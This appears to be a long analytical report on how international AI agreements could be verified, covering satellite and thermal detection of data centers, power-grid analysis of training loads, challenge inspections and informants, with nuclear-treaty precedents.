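Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. When Epoch first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers outside for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and so got 1.5 GW. Epoch noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The same mistake might have gone unnoticed if it had turned 50 MW into 150 MW.

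Substations offer a separate check. In July 2024 the Memphis power utility published a satellite image of the first Colossus site, with one planned substation marked as 150 MW. A later image showed another substation of roughly the same size, from which the Federation inferred another 150 MW. That matched the utility's announcement that xAI had asked for a second 150 MW, for 300 MW in all. Epoch's energy estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The substations gave a better estimate here, but only because the utility had stated the capacity of one of them.

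### What thermal imaging has shown

A satellite image of fans and transformers shows how much power a site could use, and a thermal image might show whether the site is using it. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a marketing article for investors, claims that the company can detect the moment a data center starts running, often days or weeks before any announcement. Its main example is a thermal image at 3.5 m resolution of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show up at different temperatures. SatVu says the pattern reveals which parts of the campus are running.

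The image is plausible evidence that thermal satellites can pick out individual pieces of equipment, but every claim about what it means comes from SatVu, including those in the trade press. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes each of them to the company. The image was also at least two years old when SatVu released it in January 2026, and the company had no satellite in orbit at the time. Payload, a space industry publication, reports that the image came from HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, that satellite worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu's claim to monitor sites "regardless of weather" can't be right, given how cloud affects thermal sensors.

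SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. Its first images, published in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. SatVu says it photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude. If so, the satellite may be able to detect a plant starting up, though a refinery burns fuel at far higher temperatures than any data center reaches.

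There is little independent evidence. In a poster from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Friedland (2025) used free Landsat 8 images to show that a large data center in Atlanta was visibly warmer than its surroundings in the first half of 2022. It is encouraging that such a coarse sensor detected the heat, but this was only one site, its location was already known, and a big roof in the sun can also be warmer than the land around it.

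At closer range, thermal imaging can clearly distinguish an idle building from a working one. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center building that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling units were all on the roof, but they were cold. An optical image alone might have led a monitor to count the building as finished and running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it too has an interest in the result. A drone, like a plane, also needs the host country's permission.

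A convincing test would have analysts sort thermal images of working data centers, idle ones, and factories that also run hot, without knowing which was which. Neither SatVu nor Friedland ran such a test. Even if thermal imaging passed, it would show how much power a site was using but not what the power was for, since a bitcoin mine and an AI data center each drawing 100 MW give off about the same heat.

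### Buildings that don't look like data centers

Some AI data centers have no obvious fans outside, the most recognisable feature, even though nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover this design. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, which would make new sites easier to identify but wouldn't help with existing ones.

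Reused industrial buildings are a more serious gap. If a company installs chips in an old factory, the monitor sees no new clearing or roof, and may have ruled the building out years ago because it was a factory. Large conversions still change the outside. xAI put its first Colossus site in a former appliance factory in Memphis, and by October 2025 satellite images showed cooling towers, air-cooled chillers, gas turbines and three substations around it. A monitor should therefore keep checking existing industrial buildings for new equipment, particularly those with a large power supply, although small conversions may add nothing that looks unusual.

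Putting a data center underground hides the building, though the site still has to get electricity in and heat out. A monitor could look for excavation, and for power lines, vents and warm spots that don't fit the site's supposed purpose. But mines and tunnels also have excavation, power lines and vents.

For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) would rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on finding secret data centers, though it would have monitors do both. Tracking works best for chips made after it starts, so satellites would remain important for finding hardware that had already gone missing.

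### Data centers under water

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed undetected. Such a cluster would draw about 150 to 200 MW. The existing projects they describe are much smaller. Microsoft's trial off Orkney drew 0.24 MW, and a Chinese facility near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Their results are calculations that nobody has tested on a real site of this size.

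Thermal satellites would probably miss a data center that releases its heat into the sea. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variation, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. In calm water, such as a lake, the calculated rise is roughly 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a monitor might detect. SatVu's sharper images wouldn't help much, because measuring the sea's temperature accurately takes two infrared channels that its camera doesn't have.

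Underwater microphones would do slightly better. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor could detect the cluster from 5 to 20 km away. For a coastal site, the sensors would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so the monitor would also need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source. An agreement would have to explicitly allow these surveys.

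Optical and radar satellites can't see an operating underwater cluster at the depth of today's commercial sites, about 35 metres, but they are much more useful during installation. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables a cluster would need. A monitor could follow these ships by their tracking signals and use radar to spot any that had switched the signals off. It could also watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. This approach would fail if the cable was laid before monitoring began, or if the work passed for an ordinary commercial project.

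Teague and colleagues consider it "comparatively unlikely" that a state would hide a data center underwater, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Sending ships out to make repairs would repeatedly expose the site. Teague and colleagues think a state determined to cheat would more probably build underground or in what looks like an ordinary industrial building, so a monitor with limited resources should worry about those first.

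### Why construction is the best time to look

According to the Federation, a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to switching on. For much of that time the work is outdoors and spread over a large area, so even free images can reveal it. At Khazna's site in Ajman, a free Sentinel-2 image confirmed the start of work in October 2024, and another from 13 November 2025 shows the roof well advanced. At one pass every five days, the satellites would have crossed the site about 80 times between those dates, so a monitor could have followed the work even if cloud had obscured most of the images. Once a data center is finished, its appearance changes very little, and the only signs of activity may be cars in the car park.

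Satellite images taken before the roof goes on may also show how the foundations are laid out, and therefore how many rows of computer racks the building will hold. Later, progress on the outdoor equipment helps predict when the site will open. At VNET's campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI saw that one building had all its chillers and lacked only part of its roof. It used the timelines of earlier buildings there to predict that this one would be running by the end of 2026.

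Detecting a data center during construction mainly helps an agreement by giving monitors more time. A monitor that noticed the foundations of a site for 100,000 H100s might have a year to confirm its suspicion and get a response before a run of 10^26 operations finished, compared with about a month if it first noticed the site when it started running.

Early satellite images rarely show what a building is for. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced its Ajman project, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. Even once building is under way, a data center's foundations, steel frame and roof look much like a warehouse's. The clearest signs of a data center, its cooling equipment and substation, appear near the end of construction. A monitor therefore has to track large unexplained construction sites as they develop and order close-up images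 when equipment starts to arrive.

Analysts can also search past satellite images. Sentinel-2's archive begins in 2015, and old commercial images are easier to get than new ones. If an informant pointed to a building years after it was finished, analysts could still look up when it was built and what the site looked like before the roof went on.

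## What can power-grid data reveal?

A data center in an old factory or under a hill may look unremarkable from orbit, but it still needs electricity day and night. A site drawing 130 MW, enough for 100,000 H100s, uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A power-grid tap is any measurement of electricity flow that a monitor uses. Taps differ mainly in whose permission the monitor needs.

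| Kind of tap | What it measures | Who controls it | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics and connection requests | Regional totals, and the planned demand of new customers | Governments, grid operators, regulators | None |
| Billing and substation records | Use by each customer or substation, every few minutes | Utilities | The utility's consent, or a legal right to the records |
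| Sensors placed with consent | Voltage and current, many times a second | Whoever the agreement names | The host state's |
| Intelligence collection | Fragments of any of the above | The state that collects them | None |

Connection requests can give an early warning, because a large customer has to ask for power before the utility can build the line. But according to ESIG's *Rapid increases in new types of large loads are driving the industry*, utilities receive many more requests than are likely to turn into buildings. A monitor who followed up every request would therefore waste a lot of time. Rules for large customers can also leave out small sites. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, defines a large load as 75 MW or more, which would include the 130 MW site but not a 13 MW one.

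*Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E* (2025) lists what the staff of Missouri's utility regulator want the utility Evergy to file before it serves a new large customer, including projected demand for the whole contract, proof that the customer controls the site, and a digital map of the facilities that will serve it. If those filings were public, they would provide much of the information that a declaration would.

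Utility records are more precise, but the monitor can't get them without cooperation. China's main grid companies are state-owned, so if China were being inspected, its government would in practice decide whether to share them. The records are also too infrequent to show some important details. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use at intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and other engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia.

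High-speed sensors fill that gap, and utilities have their own reasons to install them. The utility Evergy now requires them at large customers' sites to measure disturbances to its network. Wasil and colleagues suggest using espionage to collect grid data without consent. States keep secret how much they get this way, and a government that used such data to accuse another might have to reveal how it got them.

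Sensors in private homes can provide grid data without relying on the utility. The American company Whisker Labs has about a million of them, which measure harmonics, distortions in the smooth wave of the mains voltage. Bloomberg analysed the data and found that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings were within 50 miles of large data center activity (DatacenterDynamics, *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid*). In the Chicago area, over a third of the sensors had high average readings for nine months, according to CleanTechnica. Utilities questioned the analysis and said their own measurements were within industry standards (heise online, *AI energy hunger*).

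Even if Bloomberg is right, the finding wouldn't help much in a search. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Slovenia. Data centers and homes both cluster around cities, as does plenty of other equipment that distorts the voltage. A monitor would need to know how often high distortion occurs with no data center nearby, and the three-quarters figure doesn't give that rate.

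### Looking for power that nobody has accounted for

A monitor with access to an area's records can add up the electricity going in and subtract every use it knows about:

unexplained load = supply to the area − known loads − estimated losses

Supply means local generation plus imports, minus exports. Losses are mostly heat from wires and transformers, and the monitor also has to allow for theft and faulty meters. Subtracting known loads and losses from supply leaves a remainder. An undeclared data center missing from the list of known loads would show up there, as long as its power use was larger than the error in the records.

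Suppose the combined error is typically 2% of supply. This figure is illustrative, and the true error could be much larger in a country with old meters and a lot of electricity theft.

| | Small grid | Large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Average supply | 1,000 MW | 50,000 MW |
| Typical error | 20 MW | 1,000 MW |
| A 130 MW load, as a multiple of the error | 6.5 | 0.13 |
| A 13 MW load, as a multiple of the error | 0.65 | 0.013 |

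In the small grid, the 130 MW site is obvious. In the large one it disappears, and only something like a 2,000 MW campus would be twice the error. (Such campuses exist: *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes 2 GW training sites as already partly operating.) If the monitor wants a load to be at least twice the typical error before acting on it, the largest grid in which it could find the 130 MW site is:

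130 MW ÷ (2 × 2%) = 3,250 MW

With a 5% error, the limit falls to 1,300 MW.

The monitor can avoid this problem by dividing the large grid into 50 districts of 1,000 MW, provided it has meters on the lines between them. If it investigated every remainder above 40 MW, twice the typical error, random errors would cause about one false alarm per check across the 50 districts. With a threshold of 80 MW, they would cause almost none, and the monitor would still catch the 130 MW site about 99% of the time. It would miss the 13 MW site with either threshold.

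Some real errors are systematic. A district with a lot of electricity theft, for example, will have a large remainder every month. The monitor could instead look for sudden increases, since comparing one month with the next mostly cancels out long-standing errors. That would work for a data center that opened after monitoring began, but one already running at the start would look like part of the normal losses.

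A bigger weakness is that the method finds only loads missing from the list. If the utility lists the data center as a metal works, no demand is left unexplained. The monitor would then have to check whether each large customer's demand is plausible, for instance whether a metal works that uses 130 MW ships any metal.

The state could also falsify the totals. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. That test works only if the energy figures are more reliable than the growth figures, and a state hiding a data center has a reason to alter its energy figures too. A monitor should therefore estimate supply independently where possible, using fuel deliveries, the known capacity of power stations and thermal images of them. These estimates will be less precise than unaltered meter readings,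 so a data center will have to be larger for the monitor to detect it.

Despite these problems, a 130 MW remainder in one district is a good reason to order close-up satellite images there. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building can look ordinary but draw an unusual amount of power, or the reverse, so combining satellite images with power data narrows the search more than using either alone.

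### What training looks like on the grid

A training run draws a lot of power for weeks, but the load fluctuates widely. In each step, all the chips calculate at close to full power, then largely wait while they exchange results. An H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly when it stops calculating, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Because the chips work in lockstep, these falls add up instead of cancelling out. In the large training job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the variation came from swings that repeated 0.2 to 3 times a second. They estimate swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs.

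As a rough illustration, if the chips use half of a site's 130 MW and their power falls by 80%, the site's demand falls by about 52 MW and recovers a moment later. For the largest sites, E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports a figure of 300 MW from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

Power demand also shows slower patterns, because the chips pause when the system saves a copy of its progress and the whole job stops when a machine fails. *Large Loads* (2026), a report for the power industry by Meier, Wright and colleagues, estimates that a failure can cut 30% to 50% of the active load, and that a job may stop and restart tens of times a day. It estimates a training site's baseline demand at around 60% to 70% of its peak.

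A NERC white paper that Eubanks attached to her testimony includes a recording of a training run starting in a 50 MW block of a larger data center. At its fastest, demand changed at 1.9 times the reference capacity per second for about a quarter of a second. If the reference capacity is the block's 50 MW, demand changed by about 24 MW in that time.

Ordinary billing records would not show the fast swings because the meter records only the average load over 15 minutes. A load that swings once a second goes through 900 cycles in that time. A sensor has to take more than six readings a second, and preferably many more, to follow three swings a second.

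Simultaneous drops in power demand could reveal linked data centers. Meier and colleagues explain that when several sites train one model and a fault takes one offline, the others pause too. If a monitor saw demand fall at the same moment at three sites hundreds of kilometres apart, and could rule out a grid disturbance affecting all three, it would have good reason to ask whether they were working on the same model.

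Very large swings might be detectable from another country on the same grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second. A sensor across the border would not need the host country's permission. Locating the source of the swings would be much harder than detecting them, and the method would not work between countries whose grids don't connect.

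### Can a monitor tell training from other loads?

The size of a power load alone can't identify a training site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady 10 MW load could be a smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. The largest are around 500 MW, so even a 130 MW load has many possible explanations other than AI training.

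The pattern over time is more useful:

| Load | Over a day | Within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | High, with sudden stops and restarts | Regular swings |
| AI inference (running finished models for users) | Varies with requests | Disputed |
| Cloud computing | Follows the region's demand | Mostly steady |
| Data storage | Nearly constant | Mostly steady |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Constant, except when power is expensive | Mostly steady |
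| Aluminium smelting | Nearly constant | Mostly steady |

The difference between cloud computing and storage comes from ERCOT's analysis of its own customers, which Meier and colleagues reproduce. Cryptocurrency miners are easiest to recognise when electricity prices jump, because they switch off to save money. AI companies have usually kept running, because the computing is worth far more to them than the electricity. A large computing load that stays on through a price spike is therefore less likely to be a mine. This test works only where prices vary, and it may become less reliable as grid operators press AI companies to reduce demand in emergencies. Meier and colleagues think AI training is well suited to such reductions, because a company can stop and restart it without much loss.

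Training and inference are harder to separate, partly because experts disagree about inference. The NERC white paper found that current inference doesn't produce the rapid ramps in power demand seen in training. Meier and colleagues, writing a year later, warn that bursts of inference requests can make demand fall by 80% to 90% in under a second. Both could be right if the white paper is describing a whole data center, where many unrelated requests average out, and Meier and colleagues are describing a smaller group of chips. A regular rhythm would still point to training, but a monitor shouldn't rely on sharp falls alone.

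The best measured result comes from a sensor much closer to the chips than any on the grid. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe that took 10 million readings a second to record 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

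The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector trained on disguised samples, but not on the disguise being tested, caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, until the researchers added a rule that raised this to at least 98%. The rule may do less well against a disguise its designers haven't thought of.

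These results probably won't hold at a substation. Gargiulo and Kulp used signals that extend up to about 20,000 cycles a second, but Meier and colleagues explain that a server's power supply delays sudden changes by up to about 50 milliseconds. Much of the fine detail would be lost before it reached the grid, and the rest would be mixed with the power draw of cooling equipment and thousands of other chips.

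*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) comes closer to what a treaty monitor would do. It describes a detector that uses readings from a meter outside the chips to find the regular power swings that training produces and track them as they speed up or slow down. The tests cover a whole data center running many jobs, an operator trying to hide the training, and other loads that resemble it. But all the power data came from a mathematical model. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes a lack of real-world data on how data centers' power demand fluctuates. There appears to be no published test of how well anyone can detect AI training in real grid measurements.

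Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that it was "likely difficult" to classify chips' work from their power use when a state was trying to deceive the monitor. They thought it more feasible if the monitor had temporary access to the code, which would give it examples it knew were genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp's results give reason for more optimism about declared sites, where a monitor could put a probe next to the servers. Scher and Thiergart's judgement still looks right for undeclared sites.

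### The signature is already fading

Data center operators have reasons unrelated to treaties to get rid of the swings in their power draw. Swings at the wrong frequency can damage generators, and a utility may refuse to connect a customer that causes them. NERC is drafting reliability standards, and an engineer quoted by E&E News expects mandatory requirements for data centers.

Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies. Software can give the chips extra work during the pauses, the chips can keep their power above a set floor, or batteries and similar storage in the racks can absorb the swings in power. They recommend combining storage with one of the other two. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that would turn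 an 80% drop in a rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

A monitor should therefore not treat a smooth load as evidence of deception or that a site isn't training. Smoothing also doesn't reduce total energy use, and some methods increase it. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum power draw of 90% of the chips' maximum, energy use rose by 10.5%. At a 130 MW site, that would add as much as 14 MW, making the site slightly easier to find by adding up supply and demand. Smoothing the load with energy storage avoids most of this waste.

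### Data centers with their own power stations

If a site generates all its own electricity, no meter on the public grid will record its use. Koopmanschap and Barten call this a relatively straightforward way to evade power monitoring at any scale, and they warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation could make self-supply normal. Wasil and colleagues similarly warn that a data center inside a power station could take electricity before it reaches the grid.

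A data center that generates its own electricity can easily avoid power-grid monitoring, but other kinds of monitoring could detect its fuel supply. At an efficiency of 38%, turbines need about 340 MW of fuel energy to supply 130 MW of electricity. That is roughly 800,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, which needs a substantial pipeline, or about 800,000 litres of diesel, which would fill more than 25 large road tankers a day. Gas companies and fuel suppliers would have records of the sales, and satellites could spot the pipeline work or the traffic.

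The site would also be much hotter. A data center on the grid turns its 130 MW into heat, while the power station that supplies it releases its waste heat elsewhere. With turbines on site, all 340 MW is released there, about 2.6 times as much, some of it as very hot exhaust. Turbines are also large, stand outdoors and need air-quality permits in the United States. But a company may install more turbines than its paperwork lists, as xAI did at its first Memphis site, so permits alone can't be relied on for a full count.

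All these clues are weaker for smaller sites. A 13 MW data center would need only two or three tankers of diesel a day, or the kind of gas connection many factories already have.

Other sources of power leave different traces. Running a 130 MW site on solar power alone would take more than 10 square kilometres of panels in most places, plus an enormous number of batteries. Hydroelectric dams are harder to check because they burn no fuel and give off little heat. A monitor could estimate a dam's output from its height and the river's flow, then compare that estimate with what the operator reports sending to the grid.

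### Would the sensors put the grid at risk?

A government might accept the purpose of grid monitoring and still refuse to allow it. Detailed readings show which substations carry the most power and which lines are close to their limits, and this information would help a rival choose targets in a war. The readings could also reveal when a weapons factory was working extra shifts. A sensor with a data link also gives hackers another way into the network. These objections are serious, particularly between the United States and China.

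The monitor can reduce the exposure by asking for less detail. In the example above, monthly totals for districts of 1,000 MW would be enough to reveal the 130 MW site, though weekly totals would be better because a site that size could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The host wouldn't have to disclose how its grid behaves from minute to minute or how much power any one substation carries, but it would have to report each district separately, because a national total would hide the site.

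Joint control could reduce the exposure further. Both sides would inspect and seal the equipment, the raw readings would stay in the host country, and the monitor would receive only an agreed result, such as whether a district's unexplained load was above 80 MW. The host would want proof that the device sent nothing else, and the monitor would want proof that nobody had fed it false readings, so both would need to understand the equipment completely. That is easier with a simple meter than with a high-speed recorder. The two sides could limit the recorders to the grid connections of declared data centers, where they would reveal much less about the rest of the country's grid.

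## What do inspectors and informants add?

Satellite images and power records can make a building look suspicious, but they rarely prove what is inside. An inspector who got inside could probably tell within an hour whether it was an AI data center, a bitcoin mine or an ordinary cloud service, and the people who work there already know which it is.

### What an inspector can settle

A monitoring body would routinely inspect declared sites to check that the hardware matches the declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check a facility's design and visit during construction so that the owner can't build a hidden room. This would help address undeclared clusters inside declared campuses, which satellites can miss.

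A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site that the inspected state did not choose. On either kind of visit, the host may ask for managed access. This lets it shield unrelated secrets, for instance by covering equipment or putting away papers, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

At a suspected data center, inspectors could count the servers, read their model and serial numbers, and see how they are connected. That would show whether the building holds AI chips, how many H100-equivalents they add up to, and whether they could work together on one training run. If chipmakers kept records of serial numbers, inspectors could also trace the chips to a particular shipment, which would help with chip accounting.

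Inspectors could open a random sample of servers rather than every one. A 13 MW site with 10,000 H100s would have about 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If 5% of the servers weren't what the host claimed, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

A visit is much less useful for finding out what the chips have been computing, because the same servers can train a model or run a finished one, and the host can stop a job before inspectors arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to declared chips for this reason.

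North Korea shows how much a monitor can learn without going inside. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since April 2009, so it relies heavily on satellite images. In late 2023 it saw water pouring from the cooling system of a new reactor at Yongbyon. There were signs that the water was warm, which was consistent with the reactor starting up. But the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) says that without access the agency cannot confirm whether the facilities are operating, how they are designed or what they are for. An unremarkable industrial building would get far less attention than Yongbyon, which is one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world.

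### Why inspectors need a short list

Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that are large enough and draw enough power to be worth considering, and five of them are undeclared AI data centers. The monitor screens them all with satellite and power data. The screening flags 90% of the real sites (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings:

real sites flagged = 5 × 90% = 4.5

false alarms = 9,995 × 1% ≈ 100

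The monitor ends up with about 104 flagged sites, of which four or five are real. This is a big improvement on one building in 2,000, but an inspector sent to a flagged site would still find nothing about 96% of the time.

If inspectors choose among the flagged sites at random, the chance that they find at least one real site is:

1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here N is the number of flagged sites, d is the number of real ones among them, and n is the number of visits. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n of the N sites, so the fraction is the share of choices that miss every real site. With 100 flagged sites, four of them real, 20 visits have a 60% chance of finding at least one real site, and 50 visits have a 94% chance.

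Confirming one site may be enough to prove a violation, but it would leave most of the hidden compute in place. Fifty visits would find two of the four sites on average, and all four only about 6% of the time. The chance of finding any particular undeclared site is also much lower than 94%: about 17% with 20 visits and 43% with 50, after allowing for the 10% of real sites that screening misses. A state with one undeclared site is therefore much less likely to be caught than a state with five.

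Better screening helps far more than extra visits do:

| Screening | Sites to choose from | Real sites among them | Chance that 20 visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5 | 1% |
| 10% false alarms | about 1,000 | 4 | 8% |
| 1% false alarms | about 100 | 4 | 60% |
| 1% false alarms, then close-up images that clear nine in ten of them | about 14 | 4 | 100% |

In the last row the inspectors could visit every site on the list, and with only five visits they would find at least one real site 87% of the time. This optimistically assumes that the close-up images never lead to a real site being ruled out by mistake.

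The 60% figure also assumes that inspectors always recognise a real site when they visit it. If they recognised it only 80% of the time, the chance would fall to about 51%. But inspectors would normally start with the most suspicious buildings, which should improve their chances if the ranking is any good. They may still want to keep some visits random so that nobody can predict them.

### How often states have allowed such visits

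In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) criticize people who work on AI for often confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control treaties let states check each other's weapons, using methods that range from very intrusive visits to purely remote sensing. A US–Chinese agreement on AI would be politically like an arms control treaty, even if it borrowed many of its methods from the IAEA.

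The IAEA has by far the most experience with inspections. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also verified more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Most of this work concerns material that states have declared.

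The IAEA looks for undeclared activity through complementary access, which lets inspectors visit places other than those holding declared nuclear material. States grant it by signing an additional protocol, based on a model text from 1997. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting.

For 2023, the IAEA could vouch only for declared material in the 45 states that had full safeguards but no additional protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors the right to look around. Another 136 states had both agreements. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of them and was still evaluating the other 62, so the right to look around doesn't quickly lead to that conclusion.

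The states that matter most for AI have accepted much less nuclear inspection. The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain let the IAEA choose facilities from lists they draw up themselves. In 2023, the agency applied safeguards at only ten facilities across all five.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rule on paper. It allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). No member has requested one since the convention came into force in 1997, so nobody knows how well one would work against a determined host. The threat may have deterred some violations, but a request is also a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and a violator looks innocent.

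New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side a quota of 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at storage sites and similar facilities. Both countries used these inspections regularly for years, partly because a quota let either side inspect without accusing the other of anything. But inspectors visited places listed under the treaty, so the visits are not a precedent for searching suspicious buildings. If a monitor could use the same quota on the 100 flagged sites, it would have about a 55% chance of finding at least one of the four real ones.

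A programme of 20 to 50 challenge inspections a year would go well beyond anything rival powers have accepted. It might be more realistic to give each side an annual quota of inspections that it could use at any large building with a big power supply, without stating a suspicion.

### Staff, notice and refusals

Finding enough inspectors should be manageable. The IAEA has a core group of over 275, who spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine. That is about 51 days each, including travel and rest. If a challenge inspection took ten people one week, 50 inspections would take 3,500 days in the field, or the work of about 70 inspectors at the IAEA's rate. But the inspectors would need to know AI hardware, and could probably earn more in the industry they were inspecting.

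Who employs the inspectors also matters. Baker and colleagues note that a host may trust a third-party body more easily, but that such a body would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major power. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. This approach might also work for some inspections.

The length of notice matters more for AI chips than for a reactor, because chips are portable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter, for a total of five days. In that time, a host could remove a lot of hardware from a data center, though the cooling plant and substation would be harder to remove. A monitor could make it much harder to remove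 hardware unnoticed by photographing the site repeatedly and posting people at the exits as early as the rules allow.

Iran cleaned up sites before IAEA inspectors came. The agency had questions about four undeclared locations there, and in 2019 and 2020 its inspectors visited three of them, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan (IAEA, 2025). Iran had cleared the fourth so thoroughly that a visit wasn't worthwhile. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three sites they visited, according to a statement by the IAEA's Director General. Uranium dust is very hard to remove completely, but AI chips leave no comparable trace. Inspectors who arrived too late might find only empty racks and a power supply that nobody could explain, which would be suspicious but much weaker evidence than a sample of uranium.

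A host can also refuse an inspection. In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, describes a special inspection as a visit for cases where a state's information isn't adequate. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request forced the dispute into the open, but the inspectors never settled what was at the sites.

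Many refusals are less clear-cut. In 2023 Iran let the IAEA install cameras at workshops that made centrifuge parts, but didn't let it see the recordings. Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. In 2022 Russia declined to resume New START inspections, which had been paused for the pandemic, and the following year it suspended its participation in the treaty.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that other states could presume the host had something to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance. That would make it harder for the host to justify a refusal by calling the inspection a political stunt, but the judge couldn't force the host to let inspectors in. The consequences of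 a refusal would still depend on whether other governments were willing to impose sanctions.

### People who already know

A good tip can be more useful than a long list of flagged buildings. In the screening example, each flagged site has about a 4% chance of being an undeclared data center. If an informant named the right building only one time in four, a visit based on their tip would be about six times as likely to find one. Informants can also help find small sites and buildings that look ordinary from outside, which are the hardest to detect by satellite.

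Inspectors and informants matter especially for an agreement with a very low limit. Scher and colleagues would ban collections of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 21 kilowatts, based on the usual figure of 1.3 kilowatts per chip. No satellite or substation meter would find them, so enforcement would depend mostly on chip records and people.

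The people-based methods that Baker and colleagues propose (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) all rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation, such as data center staff and suppliers.

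If m people know about an undeclared site and each has a probability p of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

| People who know | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

The values of p are invented, and real people don't decide independently. The true figures for small groups may well be worse than those in the table, because a state that involved only ten people could choose the most loyal and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more engineering work, which would shrink the group further. Even a highly automated project would need people to build and maintain the data center, though workers such as electricians could know about the building without knowing its purpose.

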